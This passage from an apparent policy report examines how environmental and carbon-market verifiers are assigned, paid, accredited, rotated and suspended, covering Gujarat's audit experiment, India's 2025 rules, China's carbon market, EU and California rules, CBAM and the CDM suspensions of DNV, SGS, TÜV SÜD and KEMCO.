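Later evidence also points to weak supervision. India's national audit office, the CAG, found that auditors had measured noise only during the day in every case it sampled. The board hadn't taken up the auditors' non-compliance, and the CAG concluded that the High Court's orders "were not being followed prudently". Measuring noise only during the day doesn't prove that auditors falsified pollution data, but routine supervision should catch such a lapse.

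Gujarat's permanent system kept the parts of the experiment that removed the client's control over the auditor but left out the part that exposed false readings, so it differs from the system that produced the 80% fall in false compliance. Nobody appears to have measured whether the reports stayed accurate or repeated the full experiment elsewhere.

The pollution boards of two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but made no changes. Neither state already had a corps of third-party auditors or a court order requiring one. Plants in both states continued to certify their own compliance in an annual statement.

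National policy has since moved towards random assignment. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the *Environment Audit Rules*, which require registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits assigned by a project's owner but don't explain how these fit with random assignment. If owners can choose auditors for some audits, those auditors will again depend on them for business.

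A designated agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeat measurements. The government has given this role to the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*.

Private auditors are also gaining a larger role. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reported that amended guidelines allow them to visit plants and verify compliance, and that a plant's operating permit now stays valid until the authorities cancel it. Regulators will therefore lose the routine review at each renewal, so accurate audits matter more. By mid-2026 the environment minister was describing third-party audits as mandatory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental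 audits to curb illegal mining*.

### The CDM's objections to hiring verifiers itself

In September 2009, while the Gujarat experiment was under way, a panel advising the Clean Development Mechanism's Executive Board considered having the Board hire verifiers directly instead of letting developers choose them (CDM Accreditation Panel, 2009). Governments had asked the Board to find ways of making verifiers more impartial, at a time when it had begun suspending some of them.

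The panel accepted that this would remove any temptation for verifiers to favour the developer, but it listed six difficulties and recommended that developers keep hiring verifiers. It did not estimate how serious these difficulties would be or how much harm the existing arrangement does. Evidence from Gujarat helps with some of the difficulties more than others.

The panel expected that running the system fairly and openly would take substantial logistical effort. In Gujarat, the board handled assignment and fees through software it already used, but failed to carry out the back-checks. The CDM would have had a harder task because its projects spanned many countries and industries, but matching verifiers to projects would probably not have been the most demanding part.

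It also feared disputes over how the Board would divide the work. The researchers in Gujarat avoided having to judge which auditor deserved which plant by giving each firm a number of plants in proportion to its certified teams and choosing the plants at random. Auditors had little reason to object, since the scheme paid well and more of them applied than it could use. A CDM lottery would have produced more complaints if some projects were much more profitable to verify than others, unless the fees reflected the difference.

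Another concern was that verifiers wouldn't know how many projects to expect, or in which industries and regions, and that the Board might appoint a firm without enough staff. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by asking every certified auditor at the start of each year whether it wanted to take part. Even so, some were already fully booked with other clients when the first year's scheme was announced. The CDM could have asked verifiers for their capacity by industry and region, but its workload was less predictable than a fixed list of plants. Verifiers competing for developers' business also have to guess how much work they will win.

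The panel warned that the Board might unknowingly appoint a verifier with a conflict of interest, such as one whose sister company had advised the project. This is a reason to require disclosure before an appointment, whoever makes it. CDM rules already required verifiers to show that they had no conflict with a project's participants. India's 2025 rules require an auditor to sign an undertaking before each job and make random assignment subject to the conflict-of-interest rules. The Gujarat experiment provides no direct evidence on this point because its published account doesn't describe a conflict check.

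Paying verifiers was a more serious problem, which the experiment avoided by using research money. A flat fee also suited Gujarat because most of the plants were textile factories with similar costs. A CDM verifier might visit a wind farm one month and a chemical works the next, so the Board would have needed a fee schedule and a way to update it. Collecting the money would have been easier, since the CDM already charged projects fees to cover administrative costs.

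The Gujarat experiment is least informative about liability. If the Board hired an incompetent verifier and then rejected the project, the developer might blame the Board. The experiment didn't test who would pay for the developer's loss. A contract could make the verifier responsible for careless work, but an international body would still need to settle which courts could hear a claim against it.

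None of the six objections is evidence that the client-pays model produces accurate reports. Most concern administrative work that the model leaves to developers and verifiers. The panel was also willing to consider direct hiring on a smaller scale. It suggested that the Board might contract another verifier to finish the work on projects whose verifier had been suspended, and recommended studying the idea further. That arrangement would have let the Board test fees, contracts and liability on a limited number of projects.

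The CDM Accreditation Panel relied on stricter standards and better assessment of verifiers. It proposed barring verifiers from working for any client that had bought other services from them or a related company, except similar third-party checks. That would have removed the profit from consulting, but verifiers would still have depended on the client for their next verification contract. Gujarat's old scheme had also relied on certification and the threat of losing it, without much success.

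The panel also welcomed the growing number of accredited verifiers, because more competition should reduce delays. If an authority assigns verifiers to projects, it can accredit more firms to relieve a shortage without making it easier for developers to shop for a lenient verifier.

### When the state pays: China's carbon market

China's national carbon market, which began trading in 2021 with power companies, gives public authorities the role that the CDM's advisers rejected. Provincial environment departments organise the verification of emissions reports and can buy the service from outside firms, so the power company doesn't choose or pay the verifier.

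This didn't prevent false data. In March 2022 China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment publicised cases against four firms serving the market, involving falsified coal test reports and inadequate checks by verifiers.

Coal tests mattered because a power station's reported emissions depend partly on the carbon content of its coal. A company without acceptable test results had to use a default value, which regulators had set high to encourage testing. If a laboratory reported a carbon content 20% below the default, reported emissions from that coal also fell by 20%, and the company needed fewer allowances. A false report could therefore save the company far more than the test cost.

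Although the state paid the verifiers, power companies still chose and paid the laboratories that tested their coal and the consultants who helped prepare their reports. The verifiers received the documents these laboratories and consultants produced, so even an honest, careful verifier could miss the fraud by accepting a convincing laboratory certificate.

Public payment also doesn't guarantee careful work. A department that awards contracts to the lowest bidder may, like Gujarat's plants, pay too little for proper checks. And a firm that verifies for the state while selling advice to power companies still has a reason to please them. China's cabinet addressed this second problem in 2024 by barring firms from both preparing and reviewing annual emissions reports within the same province.

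Four publicised cases show that changing who pays the verifier isn't enough to prevent false reports, but they can't show how common such reports were or whether verifiers paid by the power companies would have done worse. The ministry uncovered the problems after sending its own inspectors to check the quality of emissions data, which served much the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks. For coal, an effective back-check would have to include an independent sample, because rereading a forged certificate would only turn up the same false number.

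## Writing accreditation and independence rules in the EU and California

The EU lets operators choose and pay their verifiers. It tries to keep verifiers honest by accrediting firms, checking them every year and forbidding certain other ties to their clients. California also lets companies choose their verifier, but goes further than the EU by requiring them to change verification firms after six years. Because the client still pays under both systems, the rules must make the risk of giving a false approval outweigh the value of the client's future business.

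### Getting and keeping accreditation

Every EU country must appoint a national accreditation body or use another country's. The body may be a public authority or a separate organisation that the government formally recognises. Under the European Commission's verification regulation, it must be independent of the verifiers it assesses and separate from the emissions regulator. It may not sell verification or consultancy, or own shares in a verifier.

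A firm applies for accreditation in particular activities, such as refining oil or making steel, and may verify only those. It needs an additional accreditation to check the production data used to allocate free allowances. The firm submits its written procedures, staff competence test results and impartiality records with its application. An assessment team reviews these documents and visits the firm's office to read a sample of its verification files. The team also watches some of the staff carry out a verification, which accreditation bodies call witnessing.

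If the team finds a non-conformity, meaning a failure by the firm to meet a requirement of the regulation, the accreditation body sets a deadline for the firm to explain how it will correct the problem. The body can ask for proof of the correction or come back to check. A successful firm receives a certificate that lasts at most five years.

The accreditation body must repeat the office visit and the witnessing every year, starting within 12 months of issuing the certificate. It reassesses the verifier before the certificate expires and can carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time. Verifiers must immediately report significant changes in their status or operations so that the accreditation body can decide whether an extraordinary assessment is necessary.

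A verifier that breaks the rules can lose some or all of its accreditation:

- The accreditation body may suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or narrow its scope, for any failure to meet the regulation.
- It must suspend or restrict the accreditation for a serious breach, for persistent failures or for breaking the body's own conditions.
- It must withdraw the accreditation if the verifier doesn't fix the problem that led to a suspension, or if the verifier intentionally gives false information or conceals information. A fraud conviction of a top manager or of anyone on the verification staff has the same effect.

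These decisions take effect as soon as the verifier receives notice, although it can appeal. The list doesn't include fines, so an accreditation body that considers suspension too harsh for a minor failure can only narrow the verifier's scope or ask for corrections.

### What assessors are likely to catch

Under the regulation, assessors read a "representative" sample of files, but the regulation doesn't set a number. Suppose a verifier has 40 equal clients, with one file each, and knowingly approves one false report. If the assessors read four files chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of picking the one with the false report. If they would recognise the problem half the time, the chance of exposure is 5%.

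That is enough to deter the verifier if exposure would end its business, because the threshold is then 2.5%. If the verifier would probably just be suspended and lose a tenth of its business, the threshold rises to 25% and the verifier is not deterred. The severity of the penalty therefore matters as much as the number of files that assessors read.

Withdrawal of accreditation is the most severe penalty and the hardest to justify. An accreditation body must withdraw accreditation for false information only if the verifier gave it intentionally. If the file shows only a weak, poorly supported opinion, the body may have grounds for suspension but can't easily prove that the verifier lied, and a verifier affected by self-serving bias hasn't lied.

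Witnessing has a different weakness, because the auditors know they are being watched. An auditor who usually copies last year's meter reading will presumably check the meter that day. Witnessing can show whether auditors know how to do the work, but not whether they do it when they are alone with the client. The sampled files cover those other visits, but the verifier wrote them.

The unannounced back-checks in Gujarat avoided both problems. The EU's minimum requirements for annual surveillance don't include repeat measurements. An accreditation body could use its power to hold an extraordinary assessment to repeat a measurement, but the operator or the regulator would have to give it access to the plant.

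### Sharing information with the regulator

The emissions regulator is often better placed than the accreditation body to notice a bad approval. It receives both the operator's report and the verifier's opinion, and it can inspect the plant. The European Commission therefore requires the two authorities to exchange information every year:

| Deadline | Who sends it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
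| 15 November | Verifier, to its accreditation body | Where and when it will verify, and who will be on each team |
| 31 December | Accreditation body, to regulators | Planned checks on each verifier, including the dates for witnessing |
| 1 June | Accreditation body, to regulators | Results of its assessments, complaints received and action taken |
| At least once a year | Regulator, to the accreditation body | Faults in verified reports, relevant inspection results, reviews of verifiers' files and complaints |

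If the regulator's information shows that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat it as a formal complaint. Within three months, it must hear the verifier's side, decide whether the complaint is valid, take the action it considers appropriate, and reply.

When an accreditation body suspends a verifier or withdraws its accreditation, it must tell the authorities in every EU country where the verifier works and record the decision in a public database. Investors and other outsiders can therefore find out about the suspension or withdrawal even if the verifier's clients don't disclose it.

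These exchanges matter more because verifiers work across borders. An EU country must accept certificates from another country's accreditation body if that body has passed a peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies review one another's work. It must also accept them during an evaluation that hasn't found a breach. One lenient accreditation body could therefore let weak verifiers into every national market.

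The European body that organises the peer evaluations must publish the results, and national governments must monitor their own accreditation bodies and correct any failures. But accreditation bodies may later be reviewed by the bodies they evaluate, which could make evaluators reluctant to criticise them harshly. An accreditation body can also ask its counterpart abroad to check a verifier's work there, which helps with distance and language, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

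### Ownership, consultancy and other ties

Under Article 43 of the regulation, which defines independence, neither a verifier nor any part of its legal entity may be an operator, own one or belong to one. The verifier must also be independent of organisations that trade emission allowances. Sharing managers, staff, finances or marketing with a client creates a conflict of interest.

A verifier may not check a client's report if any part of the same legal entity helped to write that report, drafted the monitoring plan or developed the monitoring method. It is also barred if it helped to build or maintain the system that records the emissions. These bans stop verifiers from checking their own work. A firm can't avoid them by moving its consultants into a sister company, because Article 43 also covers advice from organisations that share ownership, management, staff or finances with the verifier.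 The article also mentions commissions for referring clients.

The listed examples concern only advice on monitoring and reporting. A general ban on "unacceptable risk" to impartiality could cover other business, such as tax advice or the design of a new boiler, but the verifier is the first to judge what is unacceptable. The broader ban that the CDM's accreditation panel proposed would give the verifier less discretion.

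Article 43 doesn't list heavy dependence on one client as a conflict either, so a verifier that earns a fifth of its profit from a single steelmaker breaks none of the specific prohibitions. Rule-makers could cap the share of revenue a verifier earns from one client and its affiliates.

Each verifier must also have a written procedure for protecting its impartiality that covers related organisations, staff and contractors. Contractors must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. Since 2020, a verifier that checks the same operator two years running has had to consider the risk to its impartiality and take steps to reduce it. A verifier may outsource some work, but it must itself contract with the operator, carry out the independent review and issue the final report.

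The accreditation body examines the records of this procedure when a firm applies, and can examine them again in later assessments. A verifier may therefore accept a client and finish the job before anyone outside the firm checks for a conflict. Article 43 relies on verifiers to notice their own bias in time, but the experiments on self-serving bias suggest they often won't.

### Rotating the lead auditor

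The regulation, as the European Commission first adopted it in 2018, limited how long a lead auditor could work for the same airline or other aircraft operator. After six annual verifications, the auditor had to take a three-year break from verifying for that operator. The regulation set no such limit for power stations or factories.

A 2020 amendment extended auditor rotation to installations. A lead auditor who verifies the same installation for five consecutive years must take a three-year break from it. A 2024 amendment applied the same pattern, starting in 2026, to fuel suppliers in the EU's new carbon market for buildings and road transport.

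For an installation, the timeline could look like this:

| Year of the emissions | Lead auditor | Verification firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | Auditor A | Firm X |
| 2026–2028 | Auditor B, a colleague of A | Firm X |
| 2029–2033 | Auditor A again | Firm X |

Auditor A finishes checking the 2025 emissions in early 2026 and can return in early 2030 to check the 2029 emissions. During the break, A may not provide any verification services to the plant, even in a junior role. The rule applies only to people who have led the work for five years, so an auditor who has never led it can remain on the team indefinitely. Firm X keeps the client throughout.

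Verifiers can also avoid the three-year break. European Accreditation's *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers* (2025) describes a firm that planned to use one lead auditor for four years, a colleague for one year, and then the original auditor for another four. A national accreditation body asked whether it could require a longer break. European Accreditation, the association of these bodies, said it could not, because the rule applies only after five consecutive years.

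Over the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, an auditor who takes the three-year breaks can lead ten verifications of the same plant, while one who takes a year off after every four can lead 13. A limit of five verifications in any eight years would close this loophole. The older rule for aircraft operators is less open to this loophole because it refers to six annual verifications without requiring them to be consecutive.

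European Accreditation also confirmed that the count starts with emissions from 2021. An auditor who had led a plant's verification since 2013 could therefore continue through the 2025 emissions, for 13 years in a row.

Changing the lead auditor should still do some good, because it interrupts a long personal relationship and reduces the auditor's own interest in keeping a client that someone else will soon take over.

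Firm X's interest doesn't change, however, because it loses the client whether Auditor A or Auditor B refuses the report. Auditor B may also have to reject a method that a colleague approved for five years, which would embarrass the firm and invite questions about the earlier reports.

### California's limit on the firm

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, also accredits the verifiers. According to its *Mandatory GHG Reporting*, CARB accredits both firms and individuals, evaluates their work, and requires individual verifiers to apply for reaccreditation every three years. About 800 facilities and other entities report their emissions to CARB each year, and most of them need a verifier.

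Because CARB both accredits verifiers and reviews verified reports, it doesn't need the scheduled reports that EU authorities send each other. Staff who find an error in a verified report already work for the agency that can act against the verifier. But whenever CARB exposes a bad verifier, it has to admit that it accredited the firm, an embarrassment EU regulators avoid because a separate body handles accreditation.

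Until recently, California's rules differed from the EU's mainly in requiring companies to change verification firms periodically. As of September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports* barred a company from using the same verification firm or individual verifiers for more than six consecutive years. The company then had to wait at least three years before hiring them again. Because the limit also covered individuals, a verifier presumably couldn't keep a client by moving to another firm.

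The drafters anticipated several ways around the six-year limit. The count began when the company first contracted for any third-party audit of the same operations under comparable impartiality rules. This could include certification of its environmental or energy management, even if CARB had not yet accredited the verification firm. A change in the company's ownership didn't restart the count.

CARB has since amended these rules, with effect from 1 September 2026, according to its *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* says the amendments "streamline" the requirements on site visits and verifier rotation. The six-year limit may therefore have changed, so the amended text is the one to consult before applying or copying it.

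California's separate fuel standard, which aims to cut the carbon intensity of transport fuels, makes a verification firm leave a client after six years. In guidance on that programme, CARB (2025) explained that the firm can replace its verifiers from one year to the next within that limit, and that those who step aside can return to the client without a three-year break as long as they stay with the firm. The EU instead limits how long one person can lead the work and lets the firm stay.

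### What rotating the firm changes

A firm that must leave after six years has less reason to please the client in the later years. Suppose the client brings in the same profit every year and would stay for the full six years unless the firm refused to approve a report. The firm would lose five more years of profit by refusing in the first year, but nothing further from that client by refusing in the sixth, unless it hoped to return after the three-year break.

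The limit also reduces what the firm would lose if someone exposed a false approval. If the firm has 40 clients spread evenly over the six years, each has an average of 2.5 years of profit left after the current one, so exposure could lose the firm 100 client-years of profit. Refusing a first-year client could lose it five, so approving that client's false report pays when the chance of exposure is below 5%. For a sixth-year client the threshold is zero. Without rotation it would be 2.5% for every client, so rotation raises the threshold in a client's first three years, lowers it in the last three, and leaves the average unchanged.

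This calculation leaves out future clients. A firm that expects to replace each departing client has more to lose from exposure, which should make it more careful. But it also has to win those clients, and a reputation for strictness won't help. Rotation makes every company choose a new verifier at least once every six years, which gives the company another chance to look for a lenient one. Firm rotation didn't make reports reliable under Gujarat's old scheme.

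Firm rotation has two clearer advantages. It brings in a verifier with no earlier approval to defend, and it gives each firm less time to recover the loss from an artificially low first bid. But the new firm is less familiar with the plant, so it may miss errors that an experienced verifier would catch. California's 2024 text addressed this by requiring a full verification whenever a company changed verification firms. Companies that kept their verifier and received a clean opinion could choose a less intensive check in the remaining years of each compliance period, the multi-year cycle in California's carbon market.

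The same text also required a full verification the year after a negative or qualified opinion. This is a sensible precaution, but a full verification costs the client more, which gives the client another reason to press for a clean opinion. A regulator could reduce this pressure by also requiring full verification at random, so that a clean opinion wouldn't guarantee a cheaper check the following year.

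Rotation also requires enough verifiers. CARB held accreditation training in November 2020 and February 2024 and plans the next course for February 2027. If new verifiers must take this course before they start, the supply grows only every few years, and companies in specialised industries may find few firms that are both qualified and eligible.

### Grading conflicts of interest

California also collects information on conflicts of interest for each client. CARB's *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* (2019) is a form on which the verifier rates its own risk of a conflict as high, medium or low and must explain how it examined the client's operations and related companies. In the EU, a verifier documents such risks in its own records, which the accreditation body may see only later.

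Oregon's verification rules, for example, grade the risk of a conflict of interest as high, medium, or low. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules (*OAR 340-272-0500*), the risk is high if anyone at the verification firm gives the client money or another benefit to win the contract or influence the findings. It is low only if there are no grounds for a high or medium rating and the firm is still within the rotation period. *OAR 340-272-0100* sets that period at six consecutive years, followed by a wait of at least three.

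Grading is useful for facts the regulator can check, such as common ownership, earlier contracts or how long the firm has served the client. It also allows responses between approval and refusal. For example, a regulator could let a verifier with a medium rating proceed if it replaces a team member who used to work for the client.

The form is less useful for identifying bias because the verifier fills it in, and a biased verifier may sincerely tick "low". In Oregon, a verifier can also qualify for a low rating even though the client chooses and pays it. The ratings therefore measure conflicts beyond the basic one created by the client paying the verifier, and a low rating doesn't mean that the basic conflict is absent.

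### What complaints and suspensions can show

The EU's reporting rules produce counts of accredited verifiers, complaints, suspensions and withdrawals, but none of these counts measures how often verifiers approve false reports. A low number of suspensions could mean that verifiers are honest or that nobody is checking them.

Two countries with 20 verifiers each could both report one suspension even though one has ten unreliable verifiers and the other has two. This would happen if the first country's accreditation body caught 10% of its unreliable verifiers and the second's caught half. A new accreditation body that supervises more closely could make its country look worse by uncovering problems its predecessor missed.

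Withdrawals are also hard to interpret because an accreditation body must withdraw a verifier's accreditation when the verifier asks. The total therefore includes firms that left because the work wasn't profitable as well as firms that lied, unless the statistics separate them.

Complaints are likely to understate how lenient verifiers are. An operator has good reason to complain about a verifier that is slow, expensive or strict, but very little reason to complain about one that missed an error in its favour. Complaints from regulators are more informative, though the number of them depends on how many reports the regulator reviews. Official statistics would be more useful if they showed who complained and how many reports the regulator had checked.

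The number of verifiers doesn't settle the matter either, because a larger pool makes rotation easier but also helps operators to shop around.

A regulator could measure how accurate verified reports are by rechecking a random sample of them. The sample must be random because inspecting only suspicious plants will overstate the average number of errors per report. Repeating the check each year would show whether a new rule on rotation or consultancy had changed accuracy.

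### Accrediting verifiers for the carbon border charge

The EU has extended this system to plants outside its borders. Under its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. From 2026, a verifier must check a plant's emissions when an importer uses actual figures instead of default values. The plant's operator hires the verifier. A lower emissions figure reduces the importer's charge, which makes the operator's goods easier to sell in the EU.

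*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) copies much of the EU ETS system for these verifiers. It has the same five-year limit on certificates and nearly the same grounds for suspension and withdrawal. It also bans ownership links and advice on monitoring. A verifier already accredited for cement plants in the EU can apply to extend its accreditation to imported cement.

The rotation rules leave the same gap that European Accreditation found in the EU ETS. A lead auditor must take a three-year break only after leading five consecutive annual verifications of the same installation. If a colleague leads the verification for one of those years, the auditor avoids the break, and the verification firm can keep verifying the installation indefinitely.

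A verification firm based in the EU must normally apply to the accreditation body in its own country, a rule meant to keep these bodies from competing with each other. A firm based elsewhere can apply to any EU accreditation body that offers CBAM accreditation. The European Commission wanted to increase the number of verifiers and reduce their costs, but this choice also lets a foreign firm look for the quickest or least demanding accreditation body.

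Peer evaluation should limit the differences between national accreditation bodies. A body that fails its evaluation must stop all CBAM accreditation work until it passes. The EU ETS rule is less strict and leaves corrective action to the national government. But a body that has already passed an evaluation for the EU ETS is automatically exempt from a new one for up to four years, so some bodies may accredit CBAM verifiers for several years before their peers review that work.

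Distance also makes the verifiers harder to supervise. The accreditation body must still watch staff at work each year, but it can assess the verifier's office by video, whereas the EU ETS rules require a visit. With the operator's consent, verifiers can also subcontract much of the work, though not the independent review or the writing of the report. The subcontractor has to provide independent evidence that it has no conflict of interest, and the accreditation body may inspect its premises. If a local subcontractor does most of the site work, assessing only the main firm could miss the people who do it.

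EU authorities also have less to check a foreign plant's figures against. In the EU ETS, the regulator must send the accreditation body relevant results from its inspections of the plant. The equivalent list of information for CBAM covers complaints and checks of the emissions and verification reports, but doesn't mention plant inspections. A false meter reading that appears in both reports could pass these checks. The EU could make back-checks possible by requiring producers to admit a second, unannounced team if they want importers to use their actual emissions instead of the default values.

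## Inspecting and suspending verifiers under the Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism let developers choose and pay their verifiers, much as the EU ETS lets operators do, and relied on inspections to keep the verifiers honest. Between November 2008 and March 2010, its Executive Board suspended three verifiers (DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD) and partly suspended a fourth, the Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO). Each suspension ended within about four months. In every case the Board published its reasons, which show what the inspectors found and what the penalty involved.

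### How an inspection led to a suspension

Under the CDM's founding rules, published by the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention), the Board accredited verifiers and the conference of Kyoto Protocol countries formally designated them. Officially, the Board could only recommend a suspension to the conference, but its suspensions took effect immediately.

The Board's accreditation panel, which had advised against hiring verifiers directly, appointed teams to assess them. Some assessments were routine, such as surveillance visits and checks before re-accreditation. In a performance assessment, the team examined how a verifier handled particular projects. The Board could also order a spot-check if it had doubts about a verifier.

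The case of SGS, a certification firm whose accredited office was in England, shows the sequence. The CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* (2009) sets it out:

1. SGS asked the Board to allow a departure from the rules for one project. The Board noticed that the information in this request didn't match what it had received in three earlier requests, and ordered a spot-check.
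2. The panel decided what the spot-check would cover, picked the team and approved its plan.
3. The team visited SGS's office and identified six non-conformities. A representative of the firm signed the reports on them.
4. The UN climate secretariat sent SGS the team's report for comment.
5. The panel considered the report and SGS's response, then made a recommendation to the Board. SGS received the recommendation on 27 August 2009.
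6. SGS presented its case at a hearing during the Board's meeting of 8–11 September.
7. The Board suspended SGS and gave it six months to correct the problems.

To get the suspension lifted, a verifier had to correct the problems and ask for another visit. If the team confirmed the corrections, the Board could reinstate the firm and order further checks. In the 2010 cases, the Board warned that it would withdraw a firm's accreditation if its corrections were late or inadequate.

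SGS received the recommendation less than two weeks before the meeting started. The team had visited only an office, so it was much more likely to find missing records than a false measurement.

### DNV

DNV, a Norwegian firm, was the first of the four. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) gives five findings from a spot-check in Oslo:

- DNV hadn't worked out what expertise each technical area needed, and it assigned staff by broad industry sector instead.
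- It had no set frequency for internal audits, didn't follow its audit plan and hadn't audited all the regional offices that did CDM work.
- When internal reviews found problems, it usually didn't record who should fix them or by when. It also couldn't show that it had considered the issues behind the Board's own requests to review its projects.
- In a sample of five projects, the team found no evidence of what the named industry expert had contributed. It also found three cases with no record of a contract review and three with no record of how DNV had chosen the staff.
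- DNV hadn't documented its reasons for approving work. It had no evidence of a technical review for one validation, and an unqualified person had approved one verification.

At the hearing, DNV questioned whether the standards clearly required an analysis of each technical area. It also said its procedures didn't require records of contract reviews or team selection. The Board replied that some files contained a contract review and others didn't, so DNV's procedure was either unclear or inconsistently followed. DNV promised a three-year audit plan and had sent some of the missing evidence after the visit, but the Board found these steps insufficient.

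At the same meeting, the Board decided not to suspend another verifier, the Japan Consulting Institute. According to the Board's *Forty-Fourth Meeting Report* (2008), the institute also had non-conformities, but it said it had already corrected them and it supplied detailed evidence. The Board asked for a visit to verify the corrections and cleared the institute in February 2009. The institute's faults may have been milder than DNV's, but avoiding suspension also seems to have depended on how quickly a firm could document its corrections.

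The Board ended DNV's suspension in February 2009, after 11 weeks. The Board's *Forty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2009) lists as conditions a surveillance visit within three months and a review of five projects that the panel would pick at random from DNV's submissions. Random selection was important because DNV couldn't predict which files to prepare.

Six weeks later, the Board accredited DNV for three years in all 15 industry sectors. In the *Forty-Sixth Meeting Report* (2009), it gave SGS, TÜV SÜD and KEMCO the same three-year accreditation. DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD had all just passed an on-site assessment. The Board suspended SGS less than six months later, and TÜV SÜD and KEMCO a year and a day later. A recent accreditation was therefore weak evidence that a verifier's procedures were sound.

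DNV faced a second spot-check in July 2010. According to the *Fifty-Eighth Meeting Report* (2010), the Board removed the firm's sites in India and China from the inspection, then closed it that November and confirmed DNV's accreditation. The report gives no reason for leaving out these two countries, which hosted a large share of CDM projects.

### SGS

Two of the six findings on SGS concerned its internal technical review, the step in which a second person checks the team's work. SGS couldn't show that anyone independent had reviewed requests to change the monitoring plans of two projects. Its reviewers had missed the inconsistencies that prompted the spot-check, and they were also failing to catch gaps in other draft reports. EU rules rely on a similar internal review, and the SGS case shows that it can fail even at a large, established firm.

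The other findings were about staffing. SGS didn't thoroughly check that it had the right people available before taking on a job. It judged its assessors' expertise mainly by the validations and verifications they had taken part in, although the accreditation standard required work experience in the industry. It audited its lead assessors but didn't use the shortcomings it found to improve their work. In some cases, its performance appraisals had little influence on its decisions about who was competent.

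SGS told the hearing that it had made some corrections and would finish the rest by the end of October 2009. The CDM Executive Board noted that the team hadn't yet assessed any of the corrections, so it suspended SGS until the team had done so. IISD (2009), a research institute that covers UN negotiations, reported that the Board lifted the suspension at its meeting of 30 November to 4 December. The Board ordered another visit within three months, with particular attention to the first technical review finding and to staff competence. SGS passed, and the Board closed the case in May 2010.

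### TÜV SÜD

TÜV SÜD, a German firm, was a bigger loss to the market. By the end of February 2010, it had validated 1,147 projects, nearly a fifth of the total, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*. It had also verified almost 84 million of the 395 million tonnes of reductions confirmed by then.

The CDM Executive Board ordered a spot-check of TÜV SÜD in December 2009, although the Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* attributes the findings to a performance assessment. The assessment team was checking whether the firm had carried out earlier corrections when it noticed that TÜV SÜD had withdrawn several projects. The team investigated and concluded that TÜV SÜD had given some of them a positive validation opinion despite having concerns about their additionality.

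The Board found TÜV SÜD's corrective actions unsatisfactory. It agreed with the panel that the episode cast doubt on the firm's ability to give a sound opinion free from "undue pressure". It also objected to the firm's rule that three months' work experience in a technical area was enough to qualify staff.

The finding on additionality is more serious than a missing form, because no credit from a non-additional project represents a real reduction. But the Board didn't say publicly how many projects were involved, what the concerns were, or who had applied the pressure. The pressure may have come from developers, or from TÜV SÜD managers who wanted to keep clients. The finding also doesn't show that any of the projects earned undeserved credits, because the firm withdrew them.

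Self-serving bias can't fully explain the positive opinions, since somebody at TÜV SÜD had noticed a problem. But bias could still have influenced the final decision if a junior assessor raised a doubt and a more senior colleague sincerely dismissed it.

### The Korea Energy Management Corporation

KEMCO was a much smaller verifier. It had a 0.8% share of validations, according to Eco-Business, and had verified the reductions of only one project. Its problems emerged when it applied for re-accreditation.

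The CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons for rejecting the application. KEMCO still hadn't built the requirements of the CDM's validation and verification manual into its procedures, 16 months after the Board had told all verifiers to do so immediately. It also let staff qualify based on energy auditing alone.

KEMCO's existing accreditation ran until March 2012, so rejecting the application wouldn't have stopped its work. The Board therefore suspended KEMCO in 12 of the 15 sectors and let it continue in energy industries, energy demand and chemicals.

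TÜV SÜD and KEMCO both lost appeals. In each case, the appeal panel found that the firm hadn't substantiated its objections, but the panel also conducted a review and made recommendations. The Board said this went beyond the panel's mandate. Appeal panels therefore apparently had no authority to propose a different outcome.

The Board lifted both suspensions at its meeting of 26–30 July 2010, according to the *Fifty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2010). It ordered an assessment of TÜV SÜD within three months to check that the corrections were working, and the panel planned three more performance assessments of KEMCO for the same purpose. KEMCO had failed a performance assessment only two months earlier, according to the *Fifty-Fourth Meeting Report* (2010), so the Board let KEMCO resume its full range of work before knowing whether its corrections worked in practice.

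The table uses the last day of each Board meeting as the date of the decision.

| Verifier | Suspended | Findings published | Lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 5 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks |
| SGS | 11 September 2009 | 6 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | 2 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |
| KEMCO (12 of 15 sectors) | 26 March 2010 | 2 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |

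### Whether the findings reveal conflicts of interest

The suspensions are weak evidence either way on whether paying clients corrupted CDM verification. Of the 15 published findings, only the one on TÜV SÜD's validation opinions mentions pressure. The rest concern staff competence, records, internal audits and technical review. All four firms had a finding about how they qualified their staff.

The Board also said it didn't think the inconsistency in SGS's submissions had affected the number of credits already issued. That statement covers only one project, so it doesn't clear the rest of SGS's work. But it means the case that led to SGS's suspension wasn't an example of a verifier helping a client earn extra credits.

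Poor staffing could still be an indirect result of the client-pays model, if price competition left verifiers too little money for experienced staff. Rapid growth is another plausible explanation. The number of registered projects rose 22%, from 1,809 in September 2009 to 2,216 in May 2010, and verifiers hired by an authority would also have struggled to find qualified people that quickly. Developers hired all the CDM's verifiers, so there were no independently appointed firms to compare them with.

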